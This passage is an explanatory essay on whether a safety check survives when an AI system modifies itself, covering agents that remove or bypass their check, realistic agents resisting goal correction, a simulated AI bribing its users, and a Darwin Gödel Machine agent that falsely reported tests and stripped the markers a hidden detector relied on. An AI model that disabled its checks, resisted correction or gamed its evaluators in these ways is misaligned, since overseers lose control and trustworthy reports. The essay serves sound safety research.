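Simulating only a short time ahead is riskier here than elsewhere. Normally the check runs again before the next action, but once it has allowed its own removal, nothing blocks a harmful deletion an hour later. Delegating to another program can have the same effect, because that program may have no check. A rule about outcomes covers delegation if the world model predicts what the other program will do.

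A successor takes many actions, and their small risks add up, so a check that looked far enough ahead would veto every successor, even an exact copy of the present system. The check therefore needs to compare each successor with a baseline in which the present system keeps running. If the present system has a 2% chance of losing data over the next month and a faster version has a 2.1% chance, the change adds only a tenth of a percentage point. A version without the check might have a 7% chance, which adds five percentage points.

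A designer could also add a rule that the agent must not change or bypass the check. Applying this rule doesn't require a long forecast, but like any rule about actions, it can miss other ways to reach the same result. The planner might ask an administrator to switch the check off, or build a second agent that never had one. Access controls give firmer protection. If the check runs on a separate machine and the planner doesn't have the password, it would have to break in or persuade someone to help.

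If the check vetoes a change to the system, the present version stays in place, so a false veto means a missed improvement. The check can therefore reject any successor it can't assess. This matters because Rice's theorem rules out a method that assesses every program correctly.

### Why goals survive and outside rules may not

In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that almost all advanced AI systems will guard their utility functions, the formulas that score how good an outcome is, against modification, because an agent judges a proposed change by the goal it has now. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), on Omohundro's website, gives the example of a chess robot that would resist being made to value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. There are exceptions, such as a system that had become very poor and might accept payment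 to promote a marketer's products.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into mathematics and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent. In their model, every action has two parts, a move in the world and a choice of the agent's next policy or goal. They assume that the agent can make any such change at any time. The agents differ in how they value the future:

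- A **hedonistic** agent scores each future situation by the goal it will have at that time.
- An **ignorant** agent uses its present goal but assumes that it will go on acting as it does now, whatever it changes.
- A **realistic** agent uses its present goal and predicts how its changed self will act.

Their example is a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface. The bug lets it replace its goal with one that always gives the full 1 point every turn. Suppose the program expects to earn an average of 0.6 points per turn by playing chess, and would earn almost none if it stopped trying. If each turn's points count for 1% less than the previous turn's, full points forever are worth 100 points.

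| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of replacing it | What the agent does | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 60 | 100 | Replaces the goal | It may care only about surviving |
| Ignorant | 60 | 60 | Either | It may damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | 60 | About 0 | Keeps the goal | It resists correction |

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with the best possible policy, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally as judged by its original goal. Bill Hibbard's earlier proof in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) assumes that an agent changes itself only when the change is a strict improvement. The newer theorem also covers agents that choose arbitrarily between equally good options.

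The theorem implies that the realistic agent is the only one of the three that reliably keeps its goal, but it is also the one with a clear reason to discard a rule outside that goal. If the planner on the server is realistic, it values keeping the check at 300 and removing it at 800, so it would remove the check unless a veto stopped it. An ignorant planner values both at 300 and might remove the check by accident.

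Everitt and colleagues describe a close parallel. Designers often make an agent explore by trying actions that look worse, so that it can correct its model of the world. Exploring usually lowers the reward the agent expects, so a realistic agent may rewrite itself to stop exploring.

A designer could instead write the rules into the goal. The planner would then protect them along with the rest of the goal, including any mistakes in it. Everitt and colleagues expect a realistic agent to resist if its designers got the goal wrong and want to change it. Rules outside the goal are easier for people to correct, but the planner is also more likely to remove them.

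The theorem also doesn't cover the information an agent receives. The chess program might keep its goal but tamper with the program that reports who won. A planner could likewise leave the check's code alone but falsify the records the check relies on, so that harm goes unrecorded.

### Trusting a successor without predicting its moves

If forecasting a successor's behaviour is too hard, the system might try to prove that the successor will obey the rules. The proof can't list everything the successor will do, because if the present system could work that out, the successor wouldn't be any smarter. Researchers call this the Vingean principle, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

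People already trust machines on more abstract grounds. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Vingean reflection*, cites Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Its programmers did not know which moves it would make, but they understood how it searched for moves and had good reason to believe it was trying to win. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* warns that such reasoning gets harder as systems become more capable. Present methods could verify that a military drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but verifying an AI general that runs an entire war would be a different problem.

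Suppose a system acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and it is deciding whether to build a faster successor with the same requirement. It might reason that the successor is safe because the successor acts only on proofs from the same axioms, and whatever those axioms prove is true. The argument fails at the last step because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

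Löb's theorem concerns formal systems that are strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Such a system can prove "if I can prove P, then P is true" only if it can already prove P. The theorem follows from Kurt Gödel's discovery that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency:

1. Suppose a system T proves "if T proves P, then P is true".
2. Add "P is false" to T as a new axiom. The extended system then proves that T does not prove P.
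3. If T does not prove P, adding "P is false" causes no contradiction. The extended system has therefore proved its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's result, only an inconsistent system can do that. "P is false" must therefore contradict T, which means that T proves P.

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied this to AI in a 2013 paper, which the forum post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* introduces. The difficulty arises as follows:

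1. The present system can prove that its successor will take an action only after proving the action safe.
2. It can't go through those proofs in advance, since that would mean predicting everything the successor will do.
3. It therefore needs a general principle: "if these axioms prove that an action is safe, then the action is safe".
4. By Löb's theorem, the axioms can prove this principle for a given action only if they already prove that the action is safe.
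5. The system has no such proofs for actions it hasn't foreseen, so it can't approve the successor.

Adding the principle as an axiom makes the problem worse. If the enlarged system applied the principle to its own proofs, it could prove that every action is safe, including deleting the backups.

The successor may be safe, and a person who trusts the axioms can readily accept it, but the system can't reach this conclusion from its own axioms. This problem arises only if the system must approve the successor once and for all. If the old check stays in place and examines a proof for each of the successor's actions, general trust in the successor is unnecessary. The old check must then run for as long as the successor does, and its world model and rules must still apply to what the successor proposes.

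### Ways around Löb's theorem

One solution gives each successor slightly weaker axioms. A system can consistently hold that everything a weaker system proves is true. Suppose level 1 consists of the axioms of level 0 plus the statement that everything level 0 proves is true, level 2 adds the same statement about level 1, and so on. A system that starts at level 100 can approve a successor at level 99, which can approve one at level 98. After 100 generations, the system is at level 0 and can't approve another successor this way.

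A method called parametric polymorphism avoids the countdown by leaving the number of levels unspecified, so every generation can use the same axioms. However, it can't handle every goal. A comment in the forum discussion *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* explains that the basic version requires a safety condition to refer to individual time steps. "Never lose customer data" fits this form because the system can check at each step whether it has lost any, but "Test the backups eventually" does not. A stronger version lets an agent put off choosing a deadline for a while, but some goals remain hard to express.

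A system that rewrites itself may never meet a goal that has no deadline, a problem researchers call the procrastination paradox. A system that must test its backups at some point proves that its successor will do it, and so does nothing. The successor reasons the same way about its own successor, and nobody ever tests the backups. The check avoids this problem because its rules only forbid actions and never require them.

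Real AI systems mostly deal in probabilities. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares reviewed the work on proofs in a paper whose abstract appears in MIRI's *New report* (2015). They think real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but that proofs were the best formal model of abstract reasoning available at the time. According to the research agenda, many of the same obstacles appeared in early attempts to combine logic with probability.

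Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketch more favourable results for agents that maximise expected utility. They say that a property "tiles" if an agent with that property has no motive to change it. Their first result is that an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if it chooses its response to every possible observation in one calculation. But such an agent doesn't have to trust a later version of itself, so the result sidesteps the Vingean principle.

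Demski and colleagues' second result covers agents that decide one step at a time, and for it they have to assume that such an agent coordinates well with itself. In their example of how coordination can fail, an agent chooses between a green and a red button, loses its memory of the choice and chooses again. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that its other choice is red, choosing red is worth $4 on average and choosing green only $2. It may therefore choose red both times, although choosing green both times would pay twice as much. Demski and colleagues call their assumption "bold and unjustifiable" and look for weaker ones.

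Both results also assume that the agent's success depends only on what it does, not on how it decides. A check breaks this assumption because it takes time and computing power. SafePred, for example, tripled the average running time. Even a planner that never proposes a violation would have a reason to remove the check, because it could get more work done without it.

### Three designs for safe self-improvement

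The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, can rewrite any part of its code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. It must prove that even a new utility function is useful "according to the present utility function", as Hibbard's paper quotes Schmidhuber.

This protects the goal but not a separate check. If the goal counts only disk space, the system could remove the check after proving that doing so would free another 500 GB. A designer could also require a proof that the new version still obeys the rules. Löb's theorem would make that proof hard to find if the rewrite replaced the part of the system that searches for proofs.

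Ben Goertzel's GOLEM uses estimates instead of proofs. A fixed outer program searches for a better version of the program that runs the AI. It predicts how well each candidate would achieve the original goals and installs the most promising one. This resembles the check, but it does not separately reject candidates that break fixed rules. If the rules are not among the original goals, a candidate that ignores them may rank first. Goertzel supports the design with only an informal argument.

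Hibbard, in *Decision Support for Safe AI Design*, proposes that people simulate an AI before they build it:

1. A learning system watches people interact with many separate AIs of human-level ability. It builds a model of the world from these observations and takes no other action.
2. The designers place the proposed AI in a simulation based on this model and run it to a fixed end date. They repeat this several times, because the model includes chance.
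3. After the runs have finished, they explore the results on an interactive map and calculate statistics on, for example, people's health and wealth.

The designers can then find harms they had not thought to forbid. Hibbard does not expect the forecasts to be accurate, but the simulation can still reveal a bad goal because it shows the future that the AI predicts would best achieve that goal. However, the simulation relies on the same model as the AI, so if the model leaves out a side effect, the designers won't see it either.

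Hibbard also considers whether the simulated AI could affect the real world. It might work out that it is in a simulation and try to bribe the users by promising to act on their behalf if they change the simulation in its favour. The design therefore gives no value to anything after the end date, and nobody looks at the results before then. Hibbard doesn't claim to have settled the issue, and thinks the greatest risk is that the users may be tempted to let the system act for them in the real world.

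| Design | Evidence required for a new version | Who or what approves it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | Proof of higher expected utility | The machine's own program | Useful proofs are rarely available |
| GOLEM | Prediction that it will achieve the original goals | A fixed outer program | Predictions may be wrong |
| Hibbard's simulation | Simulated futures | People | People may miss a harm or misuse the system |

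### Replacing proof with tests

Systems that rewrite their own code now exist, and they rely on tests. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI are beneficial. Giving a coding agent a new testing tool, for instance, may help with one setup and confuse the agent with another. Their system makes the change and measures the result:

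1. It picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents that score well and have few descendants.
2. The agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes an improvement and edits its own code.
3. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks.
4. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The first agent could only run commands and view or overwrite whole files. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on the benchmark SWE-bench, up from 20%. On a second benchmark, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and had started making several attempts at a task and picking the best. The underlying language model and the program that chose parents and kept the archive stayed the same.

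The safeguards were also outside the part the agents were supposed to edit. The agents ran in sandboxes with time limits, and the archive recorded every change. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour, but they warn that if the tests leave out properties such as safety, the process could amplify misalignment from one generation to the next.

In a separate experiment, an agent got around a check that was scoring it. The language model sometimes falsely claimed to have used a tool, for example by writing a report of successful tests that it had never run. The researchers asked the system to fix this and scored each new agent with a hidden detector, which relied on markers in the agent's records. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by partly fixing the problem. Another still made false claims but got a perfect score after two changes, because it had removed the markers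 the detector needed, despite instructions to leave them alone.

In this real case, a system disabled a safeguard by rewriting itself, although the only damage was a wrong score. Hiding the detector reduced such cheating but did not prevent it. The agent could not reach the detector, but it could still change the code that produced the detector's evidence. An instruction to leave that code alone gave much weaker protection than locking the file would have.

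Tests also give weak guarantees about rare violations. Most agents in the SWE-bench experiment faced at most 60 tasks. If a successor broke no rule in 60 tests, its true violation rate could still be as high as 4.9%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 tests without a violation. Testing many successors makes a lucky pass more likely. Suppose 80 successors each break a rule in 5% of tasks. Each has a 4.6% chance of passing 60 tests without a violation, but the chance that at least one does is 98%.

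### Systems that also rewrite how they improve

Several later systems build on this approach. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how productive its whole line of descendants is. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task. Tests between finished versions would come too late for such an agent, so a check would have to examine each change as it happens. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) also surveys the field, describing its development from Schmidhuber's proofs to tests and then to systems that can edit their own improvement procedure.

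Zhang, Zhao and colleagues built a system of this last type in *Hyperagents* (2026). In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed procedure determines what each agent should improve. A hyperagent combines the program that does the task with the program that makes the changes, and it can edit both.

The median score for predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper rose from 0 to 0.71, although the first agent scored 0 only because its answers were in the wrong format. The score for designing rewards for a simulated robot rose from 0.06 to 0.37. The hyperagents also built a memory for lessons learned and a tool for tracking their scores, without being told to.

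The improved procedure worked in a new field too. The researchers moved hyperagents from these two tasks to grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems and let them produce new agents for 50 rounds:

| What the researchers transferred | Median gain in grading score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Only the program that does the task | 0.10 |
| Only the program that makes the changes | 0.62 |
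| Both | 0.63 |

Almost all of the benefit came from the program that makes the changes. A check that tested only a successor's task performance could therefore miss the edit with the largest effect on later successors. The check would also need to predict what kinds of changes the successor will make to itself.

The safeguards in these experiments were again outside the program that the system could edit. The hyperagents ran in sandboxes with no general access to the internet, people oversaw the experiments, and the final test questions stayed hidden. Zhang and colleagues concede that hiding the questions does not stop an agent from gaming its training score. They also expect such safeguards to become harder to rely on as self-improving systems become more capable, because a system might change faster than people can inspect it.

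In the main experiments, the hyperagents could not change how the system scored them or chose which ones would produce successors. The researchers write that this improves stability and safety but limits self-improvement. They consider making these parts editable a promising next step, and early results with the selection method suggest it is feasible. If a system could also edit its own scoring, it could raise its score by making the test easier.

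The Darwin Gödel Machine paper suggests exploring a component that the system cannot modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest of the system. A check could take that role, provided that the system also cannot modify the records the check depends on.
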